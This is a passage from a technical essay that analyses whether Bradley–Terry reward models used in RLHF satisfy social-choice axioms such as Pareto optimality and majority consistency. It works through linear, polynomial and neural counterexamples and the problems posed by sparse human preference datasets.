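### A rule defined by a minimum

In a linear reward model, the reward of a response $a$ is $\langle\theta,x_a\rangle$. Training adjusts $\theta$ and leaves the feature vector $x_a$ fixed. Halpern and colleagues describe the practical counterpart, in which developers replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with a single linear layer and train it. The reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), built on Google's Gemma-2B, end in a linear layer with 2,048 inputs, while the main impossibility proof needs only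 two.

Let $\mathcal L(\theta;\pi)$ be the loss when every rater in the profile $\pi$ compares every pair of responses, and let $U(\pi)$ again be the set of unanimous pairs. The rule satisfies PO if

$$\forall \pi\;\forall\theta:\;\bigl(\forall\theta':\ \mathcal L(\theta;\pi)\le\mathcal L(\theta';\pi)\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\;\forall (a,b)\in U(\pi):\ \langle\theta,x_a\rangle>\langle\theta,x_b\rangle .$$

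The condition in large brackets means that $\theta$ minimises the loss, so this statement has an optimisation problem nested inside a search over profiles. A counterexample consists of a profile, a minimiser for that profile, and a unanimous pair that the minimiser ranks wrongly or ties.

For a single profile the inner problem is easy. The loss is convex in $\theta$, so every local minimum is a global one, and setting the gradient to zero gives an exact test. If $w_{ab}$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, then $\theta$ is a minimiser exactly when

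$$\sum_{\{a,b\}}\bigl(\sigma(\langle\theta,x_a-x_b\rangle)-w_{ab}\bigr)\,(x_a-x_b)=0,$$

with one term for each pair. Standard software solves this equation numerically, after which one only has to look at the unanimous pairs.

The search over all profiles is harder because the shares $w_{ab}$ become unknowns alongside $\theta$, and $\sigma$ contains an exponential. SAT solvers and linear programs, like the one Berker and colleagues used for committees, therefore can't handle the problem directly. If the features are known whole numbers, substituting $z_i=e^{\theta_i}$ turns every exponential into a product of powers of the $z_i$, and the condition becomes a set of polynomial equations. Tarski's algorithm can decide these in principle, but its running time grows very quickly as variables are added. The substitution fails if the features are also unknown, or if training penalizes large parameters,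 because $\theta_i$ and $e^{\theta_i}$ then both appear in the equations.

Statements of that more general kind belong to the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation. Tarski asked whether any algorithm can decide all of them. Macintyre and Wilkie found one in the 1990s, but it relies on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved hypothesis in number theory. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that exact verification of networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units is decidable if and only if this theory is. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still described the theory's decidability as unknown in April 2026.

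For some profiles, the loss has no minimiser. For example, if all raters submit the same ranking, stretching the rewards further apart always lowers the loss. Ge and colleagues therefore let the rule output any ranking whose rewards can bring the loss arbitrarily close to its infimum.

### Free scores follow the Borda count

When each response has its own freely adjustable score, the nested problem has a neat solution. Let $n$ raters compare all pairs of $m$ responses, and let $B(a)$ be the number of these comparisons that $a$ wins, which is its Borda count. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

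$$B(a)=n\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr).$$

The fitted model predicts as many wins for each response as it had in the data. In the earlier example with three raters, the scores were $\ln 5$, $\ln 5$ and 0. Since $\sigma(\ln 5)=5/6$, the formula gives $3(1/2+5/6)=4$ wins for $a$ and $3(1/6+1/6)=1$ for $c$, which match the actual counts.

Now add $n/2$ to both sides, as if each response also met itself and won half the time. The equation becomes $B(a)+n/2=n\,f(r(a))$ with

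$$f(t)=\sum_{b}\sigma\bigl(t-r(b)\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over all responses. The function $f$ is the same for every response and strictly increasing, so $r(a)>r(b)$ holds exactly when $B(a)>B(b)$. Halpern and colleagues, who give this proof in a slightly more general form, trace the equation for the wins back to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

PO follows. If every rater prefers $a$ to $b$, then on every ballot $a$ beats $b$ and everything that $b$ beats, so $B(a)\ge B(b)+n$. This means that $f(r(a))$ exceeds $f(r(b))$ by at least 1. Since the slope of $f$ is at most $m/4$, the reward gap $r(a)-r(b)$ is at least $4/m$, which is 1 when there are four responses.

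The proof assumes a finite minimiser. If none exists, the responses split into groups, and all raters rank every member of a higher group above every member of a lower one. As the loss approaches its lower limit, the groups' rewards move further apart in the agreed order. The argument above applies within each group, so PO still holds.

The same results hold for a linear model as long as its features do not restrict the differences between rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that for three responses in the plane that do not lie on a line, some $\theta$ produces any given reward differences, so any finite minimiser satisfies PO. In general, $d$ features allow this freedom for at most $d+1$ responses, and a reward model that has to score any text will be used on far more than that.

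### Four responses in the plane

Suppose two thirds of the raters score each response by its dot product with $(1,1)$ and one third by its dot product with $(-1,0)$. The responses are $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$, $c=(0,0)$ and $c'=\varepsilon(-0.8,\,1)$, which is close to $c$ because $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. From best to worst, the majority ranks them $a, b, c', c$ and the minority ranks them $c', c, b, a$. The two groups disagree about every pair except $c'$ and $c$, where both prefer $c'$.

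As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, $c'$ merges with $c$, and the condition for a minimum becomes two equations in $r(a)$ and $r(b)$:

$$\bigl(\sigma(r(a)-r(b))-\tfrac23\bigr)+2\bigl(\sigma(r(a))-\tfrac23\bigr)=0,$$

$$-\bigl(\sigma(r(a)-r(b))-\tfrac23\bigr)+2\bigl(\sigma(r(b))-\tfrac23\bigr)=0.$$

The factors of 2 appear because $a$ and $b$ are each compared with both $c$ and its copy $c'$. The solution is $r(a)\approx0.876$ and $r(b)\approx0.521$, which corresponds to $\theta\approx(0.355,\,0.165)$. With this $\theta$, $c'$ gets a reward of about $\varepsilon(-0.8\times0.355+0.165)\approx-0.12\,\varepsilon$, while $c$ gets 0. The minimiser changes continuously with $\varepsilon$, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ the model ranks $c'$ below $c$.

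With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the exact minimiser is about $(0.331,\,0.207)$. The table compares its rewards with those of freely adjustable scores fitted to the same comparisons.

| Response | Features | Score for two thirds of raters | Score for one third | Free scores | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| $c'$ | (−0.008, 0.01) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 1.14 | −0.0006 |
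| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With free scores, $c'$ scores more than a point above $c$, in line with the bound of $4/m$. The linear model ranks $c$ above $c'$, which violates PO. It also violates PMC, because a linear reward with $\theta=(1,1)$ can produce the majority's ranking, but the fitted model does not.

The reversal occurs only when the copy is very close. It disappears once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.019, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the model ranks $c'$ above $c$ by 0.05. The reversed lead is also only 0.0006, which hardly changes what a language model writes, even when developers optimise hard against the reward. Still, near-copies are common. Halpern and colleagues note that responses sampled from a language model often express the same answer in slightly different words.

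The margin in the loss is equally small. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the minimum loss, averaged over raters, is 3.90328, and the lowest loss of any $\theta$ that ranks $c'$ at least as high as $c$ is 3.90341. A training run that stops 0.0002 above the minimum could return either order. Checking an axiom of the rule on this profile therefore requires solving the inner problem to more digits than training would need.

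### Why the fitted model gives up a unanimous pair

Ge and colleagues prove that, for a whole family of losses, any linear rule that minimises the loss fails both PO and PMC. Let $\ell(t)$ be the penalty when the losing response's reward minus the winning response's is $t$. The family contains every $\ell$ that takes some value below $\ell(0)$ and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. It includes the Bradley–Terry loss, $\ell(t)=\ln(1+e^t)$, and the hinge loss, $\max(0,1+t)$. The condition on $\ell(0)$ excludes losses like $\max(0,t)$, for which $\theta=0$ is optimal and every ranking would count as an output.

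Their proof starts from the points $a$, $b$ and $c$ above and adds a near-copy of each. When the copies coincide with the originals, each comparison between two different points occurs four times and the minimisers are unchanged. The proof then moves the copy of $c$ in a direction that both groups of raters like but in which the minimiser's reward decreases. By a continuity theorem, if the displacement is small enough, every minimiser still gives the copy a lower reward than $c$. Hollender and Kraiczy noticed that copying one point is enough, which reduces the number of responses from six to four.

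They also attribute the failure to the limited length of $\theta$. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss penalizes a large reward difference in either direction, so widespread disagreement keeps $\theta$ short. A short $\theta$ can't separate all pairs well, and minimizing the loss favors separating pairs whose feature vectors lie far apart.

An explicit limit on the length of $\theta$ has the same effect even with a single rater. Let the rater's direction be $(0.5,\,1)$ and the responses be $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.01,\,0.01)$, so that the rater's ranking is $a, c, b$. If $\theta$ must have length 1, the best choice is about $(1.000,\,0.004)$. This separates $a$ widely from the other two, but it gives $c$ a reward of about $-0.01$, which places $c$ below $b$ even though the only rater prefers $c$.

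When each response has its own free score, minimizing the loss imposes one equation per response, so each response's predicted wins must match its actual wins. A linear model with $d$ features has only $d$ equations, which make the feature-weighted averages of predicted and actual wins match. In the four-response example, there are two equations for six pairs. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer $a$ to $b$ and 70% prefer $a$ to $c$, when the true share is 67% for both. It predicts that 49.99% prefer $c'$ to $c$, when the true share is 100%. These errors, each multiplied by its difference in features, sum to zero.

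Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, turn this condition into a statement about welfare. They define a model's impact as the average of (p − 1/2)(x − y) over the choices it faces in use, where x and y are the feature vectors of the first and second options and p is the probability that the model chooses the first. If each rater's utility is linear in the features, the impact determines how much every rater gains or loses. At any point where the gradient of the loss is zero, the model has the same impact as a lottery that answers each query by copying the choice of a randomly drawn rater. This equality requires the model to face the same mix of queries in training and in use.

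They derive from this identity that the training method is strategyproof and unanimous in the limit where raters make no random errors. This is consistent with the theorem above and with Lederer's result that a rater can gain by misreporting, because the terms are defined differently. "Unanimous" here covers only the case where all raters have identical preferences. The raters in the four-response example agree on one pair and disagree on five, so the guarantee does not apply to them. "Strategyproof" refers to a rater's average welfare under a model that chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, whereas Lederer compared the final ranking with the rater's own. A model can, on average, treat every rater as the lottery would and still reverse a pair on which they all agree.

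### Using only the majority's choices

Fitting a linear model to the majority's choice on each pair, instead of to the individual choices, restores PMC. Suppose some $\theta$ produces a ranking that matches the majority preferences. Scaling up that $\theta$ drives the loss on every pair towards its lower limit. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong and has a loss of at least $\ell(0)$ on that pair. The argument, from Ge and colleagues, requires only a nondecreasing loss with values below $\ell(0)$.

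The linear model still cannot guarantee PO, and changing the loss cannot fix this. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule satisfies PO if it depends only on which response wins each pairwise majority contest. Without the restriction to linear rewards, the Copeland rule satisfies PO using only this information.

The proof uses nine responses, each with four features. Eight of them, $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ for $i=1,\dots,4$, are at plus and minus the $i$-th unit vector, and the ninth is $c^*=(1/5,1/5,1/5,1/5)$. The reward of $c^*$ is one fifth of the sum of the four parameters. Unless the parameters are all zero, this is less than the largest absolute value among them, which is the reward of one of the other eight responses. So no linear reward function can put $c^*$ strictly first.

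Five raters each rank one of the $c_i^+$ first, $c^*$ second, then the remaining $c_i^+$, and the four $c_i^-$ last. For each $i$ there is a profile of this form in which nobody ranks $c_i^+$ first, so everybody prefers $c^*$ to it. The majority winner of each pair is the same in all four profiles. A rule that depends only on those winners must therefore give the same output on all four, and that output places some response above $c^*$. If the response is $c_i^+$, the rule violates PO on the $i$-th profile. If it is one of the $c_i^-$, the rule violates PO on all four profiles.

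Rules that use more information can do better. Ge and colleagues construct one, leximax Copeland subject to PO, that satisfies both axioms. However, restricting a good voting rule to the rankings a linear reward can produce is not enough to satisfy both. The Kemeny rule satisfies PO in ordinary elections, but they show that it loses this property under that restriction.

### Polynomials and small neural networks

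Free scores satisfy PO, but linear rewards can violate it. For any given list of responses, a more flexible reward model fixes this, because a polynomial of high enough degree can take any values at finitely many points, which makes the scores free again. Hollender and Kraiczy instead fix the degree first and then look for a list of responses on which polynomial rewards of that degree violate PO.

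Their theorem applies to losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with $\ell'(0)>0$. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, but the hinge loss doesn't because it is not strictly convex. For every degree $d$, minimising such a loss over polynomials of degree at most $d$ fails PO and PMC. This holds even with two features and three raters, two of whom share the direction $(1,0)$ while the third has $(0,1)$.

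The construction starts with the rewards that the responses would receive if each could be scored freely and the one unanimous pair sat at a single point. It then places the other responses so that the polynomial $-x-y$ takes those values, with $d+1$ responses on each of $d$ parallel lines. A polynomial of degree $d$ that vanishes at all these points and at the origin must be zero everywhere, so $-x-y$ is the only minimiser. Finally, the construction moves the unanimous pair slightly apart, to $(0,0)$ and $(\delta,\delta)$. All three raters prefer the second point, but $-x-y$ gives it the lower reward. The list has $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for linear rewards, 8 for quadratic ones and 112 for degree 10.

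Their second theorem covers neural networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of $d$ ReLU units. Under the same conditions on the loss, for every width $d\ge2$ there is a finite bound $W$ such that the rule fails PO when all parameters must lie between $-W$ and $W$. The theorem is stated only for PO, but the reversed pair in its construction also violates PMC, because two of the three raters have identical rankings and so form a majority.

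Unlike the loss for polynomials, the loss for networks is not convex in the parameters, so different networks can be equally good, and the proof has to cover all of them. It does this by placing many responses in the plane. A network with $d$ ReLU units divides the plane into at most $q=1+d+d(d-1)/2$ regions on which it is linear. Each of $d$ strips contains $3q$ responses, so at least three responses in each strip share a region, and three points not on a common line determine a linear function. This fixes enough of every optimal network to show that they all agree near the unanimous pair. The list has 27 responses for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10.

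Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of fixed features, and to transformers of any fixed architecture. Changing the data does restore PO in their analysis, under idealised assumptions about which directions the comparisons cover.

A richer set of features also has drawbacks. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the gap between a reward model's loss and the best achievable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features fail to distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can match, such as majority cycles.

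Their example has three responses, where two thirds of choices favour $y_1$ over $y_2$, two thirds favour $y_2$ over $y_3$, and two thirds favour $y_3$ over $y_1$. If the features separate all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, the best scores are all equal, and the cycle adds about 0.057 to the loss per comparison. A single feature that cannot tell $y_1$ from $y_3$ hides the cycle, and the same 0.057 appears as embedding loss instead. On two datasets of human preferences, about jokes and sushi, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the researchers added feature dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

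This is only partly relevant to the axioms. Two responses with identical features always get identical rewards, so a model with coarse features violates PO whenever the raters agree on which of two such responses is better. Finer features remove that violation. The cycles they expose raise the loss but violate neither axiom, since PMC applies only when the majority preferences are acyclic. The split therefore helps explain why a reward model fits badly, but a poor fit is not evidence that the model violates an axiom.

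### Proof and search

A computer search could have found the four-response example. A linear model with $d$ fixed features can produce at most $m^{O(d)}$ rankings of $m$ responses. Four points in the plane have six lines between them, so a linear model can rank them in at most 12 ways. Ignoring which rater gave which ranking, three raters can then form at most 364 profiles, and a computer can quickly fit a model to each.

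The method does not scale far beyond that. Ten responses in the plane allow at most 90 of the 3.6 million possible rankings, but forty raters can still combine these into about $4\times10^{33}$ profiles. The features are a bigger obstacle because they vary continuously and each placement needs a separate search. In the direction chosen above, the violation occurs only if $c'$ lies within about 0.025 of $c$. A search over a coarse grid of placements would have missed it and made the rule appear to satisfy PO.

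The proofs avoid this by solving for the minimiser of a simpler profile, in which two responses coincide. They then use continuity to extend the result to the final profile without solving for its minimiser. This lets one argument cover every convex loss in the family and another cover every polynomial degree. For the theorem about majority-based rules, the hard part was choosing the nine feature vectors. Once they are fixed, only finitely many rankings and profiles remain, so a SAT solver could confirm the theorem. Hollender and Kraiczy used GPT-6 to complete the proof of a further counterexample and then verified it themselves.

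Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Nasipuri and colleagues instead take the features and comparisons as given and measure how far they are from allowing a linear reward that satisfies the axioms.

### Deep networks and the missing rule

For a linear model, "the rule" has a definite meaning because the profile determines the loss, and the loss determines the set of minimisers. But when developers train a whole language model as a reward model, they run an optimiser for a limited time without reaching a known minimum, so the result depends on where the optimiser starts and how long it runs.

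*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measures how much rewards vary across ten reward models trained under identical conditions. The models scored the same responses on a scale from 1 to 20. For the preferred responses in a set of chat prompts, the median variance across the models was 3.81, a standard deviation of almost two points. Part of this variance is harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's rewards changes no ranking. But the difference between the preferred and the rejected response also varied, so some of the models disagreed about which response was better. The mean variance of this difference was 2.37 on chat prompts and only 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

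Such figures may understate the problem because the ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* share one partly trained language model and differ in their final layers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models agreed substantially less when their underlying language models came from different pretraining runs. Benchmark averages can also hide variation. Over five random seeds, the reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) varied by about 0.011 in their overall score on the benchmark RewardBench 2, but by 0.072 in a category that depends on subtle differences between responses.

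Verifying PO for such a procedure first requires defining its output. One option is to treat the random seed as part of the input and require the axiom to hold for every seed, which adds another quantifier to the problem. Another is to require it to hold only with high probability over seeds, which makes it a statistical claim. A third is to check a single trained network and its training comparisons instead of the rule.

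## Preference datasets with few comparisons from each rater

Checking a trained reward model against its own training comparisons requires a profile, and the theorems so far assume one in which every rater ranks every response. In real datasets, each rater judges only a tiny fraction of the responses, and often nobody else judges the same ones.

### How much of the profile exists

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to talk to language models about topics they chose. Each person wrote an opening message, scored up to four responses to it from 1 to 100, and then scored two responses in every later turn. This produced 68,371 scored responses to 27,172 messages. Because participants wrote their own prompts, no two judged the same item.

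MultiPref has more overlap, since two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports a pool of 227 raters. Raters for the Community Alignment dataset picked the best of four responses, and some of the prompts went to many raters (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The table also includes HH, an older Anthropic dataset that does not identify its raters. A "choice" is one rater's verdict on one set of responses.

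| Dataset | Raters | Choices | Choices per rater | Raters on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 (mean) | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) | 1 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 41,844 | 184 (mean) | 4 for each pair |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

MultiPref draws on six models. If all six answered every prompt, there would be 15 pairs per prompt, and a complete profile would need about 18 million judgements. MultiPref has 0.23% of them. Two randomly chosen raters have judged an average of 2.4 pairs in common. In PRISM, only one of the 1,500 raters judged each pair. On a Community Alignment prompt with ten raters, 0.3% of the pool took part, and each rater picked the best of four responses, which settles only three of the six pairs.

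Preference datasets usually have one label per pair. *ResponseRank* randomly keeps one of MultiPref's four labels for each pair to imitate ordinary data collection. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgements of every response, and one of their four datasets has reward models instead of human raters.

The choice of responses also limits what a dataset can show. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 language models. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed values centred on security and survival, although many people in their survey preferred such answers. For the Community Alignment dataset, they therefore had one model write several responses at once, meant to represent different values. Raters in an ordinary dataset may agree partly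 because they were never shown the answers they would have disagreed about.

### What the axioms require when labels are missing

PO can be read in two ways when labels are missing. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) apply it to any pair whose available comparisons all agree. If a dataset has one label per pair, every pair counts as unanimous, so PO requires the reward model to reproduce every label. Hollender and Kraiczy apply PO only to pairs that every rater has judged. No pair in PRISM, MultiPref or Community Alignment meets that condition, so every reward model satisfies PO on these datasets.

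A compromise is to count only the raters who judged the pair. MultiPref then has an electorate of four, whose members vary from pair to pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that on 27.6% of the pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 23.6% of those pairs, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers'. All four raters therefore gave the same label on about 21% of all pairs, and some of those labels were ties. Larger panels are unanimous less often. If each rater independently prefers $a$ with probability 0.9, four raters all choose it 66% of the time, and forty raters all choose it 1.5% of the time.

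Published figures can overstate agreement when a dataset leaves out examples on which raters disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per pair, and noted that its original release had left out examples with high disagreement. With those restored, raters preferred different responses on 24% of pairs, compared with 39% in MultiPref. Carelessness explains little of this, since more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt.

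PMC depends on which response the majority prefers, and a single label is weak evidence of that. If 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, a single label favours $b$ 40% of the time. Four labels favour $a$ in about 48% of cases, split evenly in 35% and favour $b$ in 18%. Confidence bounds can quantify this error, but only if a pair has several labels. PMC also requires nothing when majority preferences form a cycle, and cycles are common when there are many responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

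Missing labels do not affect the definitions of data monotonicity and input monotonicity, neither of which requires a complete profile.

### Completing the missing preferences

A standard way to handle incomplete ballots in social choice theory is to consider the full rankings consistent with them. Each rater's comparisons, and whatever follows from them by transitivity, form a partial order. A completion replaces every rater's partial order with a full ranking that extends it. One can then require an axiom to hold in every completion, so that it holds whatever the raters would have said about the remaining pairs.

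The three-rater example from the first section, with the rankings $abc$, $abc$ and $bca$, shows the difficulty. Suppose the dataset contains only one comparison from each rater: rater 1 prefers $a$ to $b$, rater 2 prefers $b$ to $c$, and rater 3 prefers $c$ to $a$. Each comparison is compatible with three full rankings, so there are 27 ways to complete the dataset.

In 24 of the 27 completions, the majority preferences form a ranking, and all six possible rankings occur. In the other three, they form a cycle. In nine completions, all the raters agree about one pair. They prefer $a$ to $b$ in three of these, $b$ to $c$ in another three, and $c$ to $a$ in the last three. To satisfy PO in all 27, a reward model would need $r(a)>r(b)>r(c)>r(a)$, which is impossible. Bradley–Terry fitting gives all three responses the same score, so it violates PO in nine completions and PMC in 24. The raters'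 actual rankings are one of the completions where it violates both.

Some completion makes everyone prefer $a$ to $b$ unless a rater's comparisons imply the opposite. If PO must hold in every completion, the reward model must therefore follow every label that no other rater contradicts, as in Xiao and colleagues' reading. It must also satisfy both $r(a)>r(b)$ and $r(b)>r(a)$ for any pair that no rater's comparisons settle, so a single such pair makes the requirement impossible to meet.

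The workable alternative covers only pairs that are unanimous in every completion, meaning that each rater's own comparisons already imply the same preference. A computer can find these pairs quickly by adding the implied comparisons for each rater and keeping those that all raters share. It finds none in the example. The computation for PO is therefore easy, but with sparse data there are no pairs to check.

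Computation becomes harder when the question is which response a voting rule selects. A response is a possible winner if it wins in at least one completion of the raters' partial rankings, and a necessary winner if it wins in all of them. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) classifies the complexity of both problems for the common rules. Borda and Copeland matter most here, because Bradley–Terry fitting with free scores and complete comparisons ranks responses as Borda does, and fitting to majority choices ranks them as Copeland does.

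| Rule | Can this response still win? | Is it certain to win? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Borda | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Copeland | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. The two Borda entries differ because of how many rivals a single completion must account for. To show that $c$ is not certain to win, one only needs to find a rival that overtakes it in some completion. For a given rival, one can complete each ballot separately in the way that most favours the rival over $c$, then add up the scores. Showing that $c$ can still win requires a single completion that keeps every rival from overtaking $c$, and lowering one rival on a ballot may raise another.

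These results are less relevant to preference datasets than they seem, because the hardness appears only as the number of responses grows. For any fixed number, such as the four in Community Alignment, both problems take polynomial time if all votes count equally and the rule is easy to compute. The difficult cases also involve ballots that are almost complete. Xia and Conitzer's hardness proof for Borda needs at most four undetermined pairs per ballot.

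*The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (Chakraborty and Kolaitis, 2020) studies ballots on which each voter ranks only some of the candidates, which are closer to those of a preference dataset. The possible-winner problem remains NP-complete for Borda, but the proof uses ballots with at most two candidates missing. Neither paper shows how hard the problem is when every rater has compared only one pair.

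A rater who picks the best of four responses puts one on top and leaves the rest unordered. This is a special case of a ballot that sorts candidates into ranked groups. According to *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020), the possible-winner problem becomes easy on ranked-group ballots for every scoring rule with just two distinct score values. This doesn't include Borda, which has more than two when there are three or more responses.

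Another measure is the share of completions in which an axiom fails, which is nine out of 27 for PO in the example. Computing this share generally requires counting the rankings that extend a partial order. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that this counting problem is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of counting certificates. *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (2018) shows that it remains #P-complete even if no response both beats one response and loses to another.

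The standard exact method takes about $2^m$ steps for $m$ responses, because it may have to consider every subset of them. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n* (Oka, 2026) reduced this to about $1.791^m$, the first improvement that works for every partial order. For 50 responses, ignoring smaller factors, that is about 250 times fewer steps, but still more than $10^{12}$.

The completions of the ballots in these datasets are easy to count. When a rater picks the best of four responses, $3!=6$ rankings remain possible, so ten raters who judge the same prompt have $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, completions. But a share of these completions is not the probability that a reward model violates the axiom. Reading it that way assumes that the raters' missing preferences are independent and that every completion is equally likely, while real raters agree somewhat more than chance would predict.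 Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Collecting a few more comparisons from each rater can help more than any computation on the missing ones. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, when preferences are linear, one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split between strong opposing views. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover how common each type of rater is.

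### When each pair has one label

Xiao and colleagues use the shortage of labels to argue in favour of RLHF. They ask why RLHF works well in practice although its reward-modelling step violates so many axioms. To answer this, they assume that exactly one rater compares each pair of responses. Different raters may compare different pairs, and even one rater's comparisons may form a cycle.

Under this assumption, they prove that Bradley–Terry fitting with free scores satisfies PMC and ranks a response first if it beats every other. Each pair's recorded preference share is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of pairs it wins, which is also its Copeland score. If the labels form a ranking of $m$ responses, the top one wins $m-1$ pairs, the next wins $m-2$, and so on, so the fitted scores follow that order. PO, as they interpret it, still fails when the labels form a cycle, as in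 the example above, because the scores tie and the model reproduces none of the labels, each of which counts as unanimous.

The weak point is the word "majority", which here means a majority of one. Take the three raters again and draw one at random, independently, to label each pair. The label for $b$ and $c$ always favours $b$. The other two labels depend on the draw:

| Labels drawn | Probability | Fitted ranking |
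|---|---|---|
| $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ | 4/9 | $a, b, c$ |
| $a$ beats $b$, $c$ beats $a$ | 2/9 | three-way tie |
| $b$ beats $a$, $a$ beats $c$ | 2/9 | $b, a, c$ |
| $b$ and $c$ beat $a$ | 1/9 | $b, c, a$ |

The fit satisfies PMC as the theorem defines it in all four cases, but it matches the three raters' true majority ranking in only 4/9 of draws. In another 2/9 it ties $b$ with $c$, although all three raters prefer $b$. Collecting all nine comparisons would remove the randomness, but the fit would still not match the majority ranking, because the ordinary loss then ties $a$ with $b$ every time.

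For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose fitting to the majority's choice, as many developers already do. If $P(y_i\succ y_j)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_i$ to $y_j$, the new objective is

$$\min_r\;-\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbf 1\bigl[P(y_i\succ y_j)>\tfrac12\bigr]\,\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_i)-r(y_j)\bigr).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With complete rankings, this method provably satisfies both PMC and PO because its scores follow the Copeland rule. PO holds because if everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ beats $b$ and everything that $b$ beats. The equivalence with Copeland requires every pair to have a majority, which an odd number of raters guarantees. MultiPref has four raters per pair, and an even split removes the pair from the sum. The proof also requires scores that can vary freely, so it does not cover linear reward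 models.

The new objective ignores the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels favour one response about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree. Training on all the individual labels did not fix this, so aggregation is not the only cause.

Part of the assumption is easy to test by counting the labels. MultiPref and the shared prompts of Community Alignment violate it. In PRISM's opening turns, one person scores all the responses to a message, so the assumption holds except when scores are tied. But scores on a single scale cannot form a cycle, so in this case the theorem guarantees only that the model reproduces one person's ranking.

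A dataset with one label per pair cannot show whether the label matches what most people would choose. MultiPref gives some idea of how often a second label would differ, since its two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate verdict. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with the majority axioms under the assumption of one label per pair "largely incidental", a result of the cost of hiring a second labeller.

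### Principles or groups as raters

PO fits more naturally when the raters are a handful of written principles. A few principles agree more often than a crowd does, and a language model can judge every pair of responses under each principle, so no comparisons are missing.

This makes the profile complete, but not necessarily reliable. Jha had three language models judge overall preference on MultiPref pairs, and swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24–45% of them. When only the format of the answer changed, one judge gave the same verdict on 47.2% of a sample. Verdicts on single principles may be more consistent, but a checker would need to run each comparison in both orders before calling a pair unanimous. Halpern and colleagues add that a list of principles results from aggregating people's preferences, so people still disagree when choosing the list.

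For human raters, unanimity between groups is a more realistic condition than unanimity between individuals. It requires $r(a)>r(b)$ whenever a majority in every group prefers $a$ to $b$. These pairs include every pair on which all individuals agree, and the overall majority prefers $a$ in each of them. They can form a cycle only if every group's majority preferences contain that cycle. A reward model that reverses such a pair contradicts the majority in every group, which is a serious failure even if some individuals in each group approve.

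The result depends on how one groups the raters. MultiPref has two obvious groups, experts and crowdworkers. On pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead group raters by their favourite response. Pairwise data narrows the possible sizes of these groups but does not determine them.

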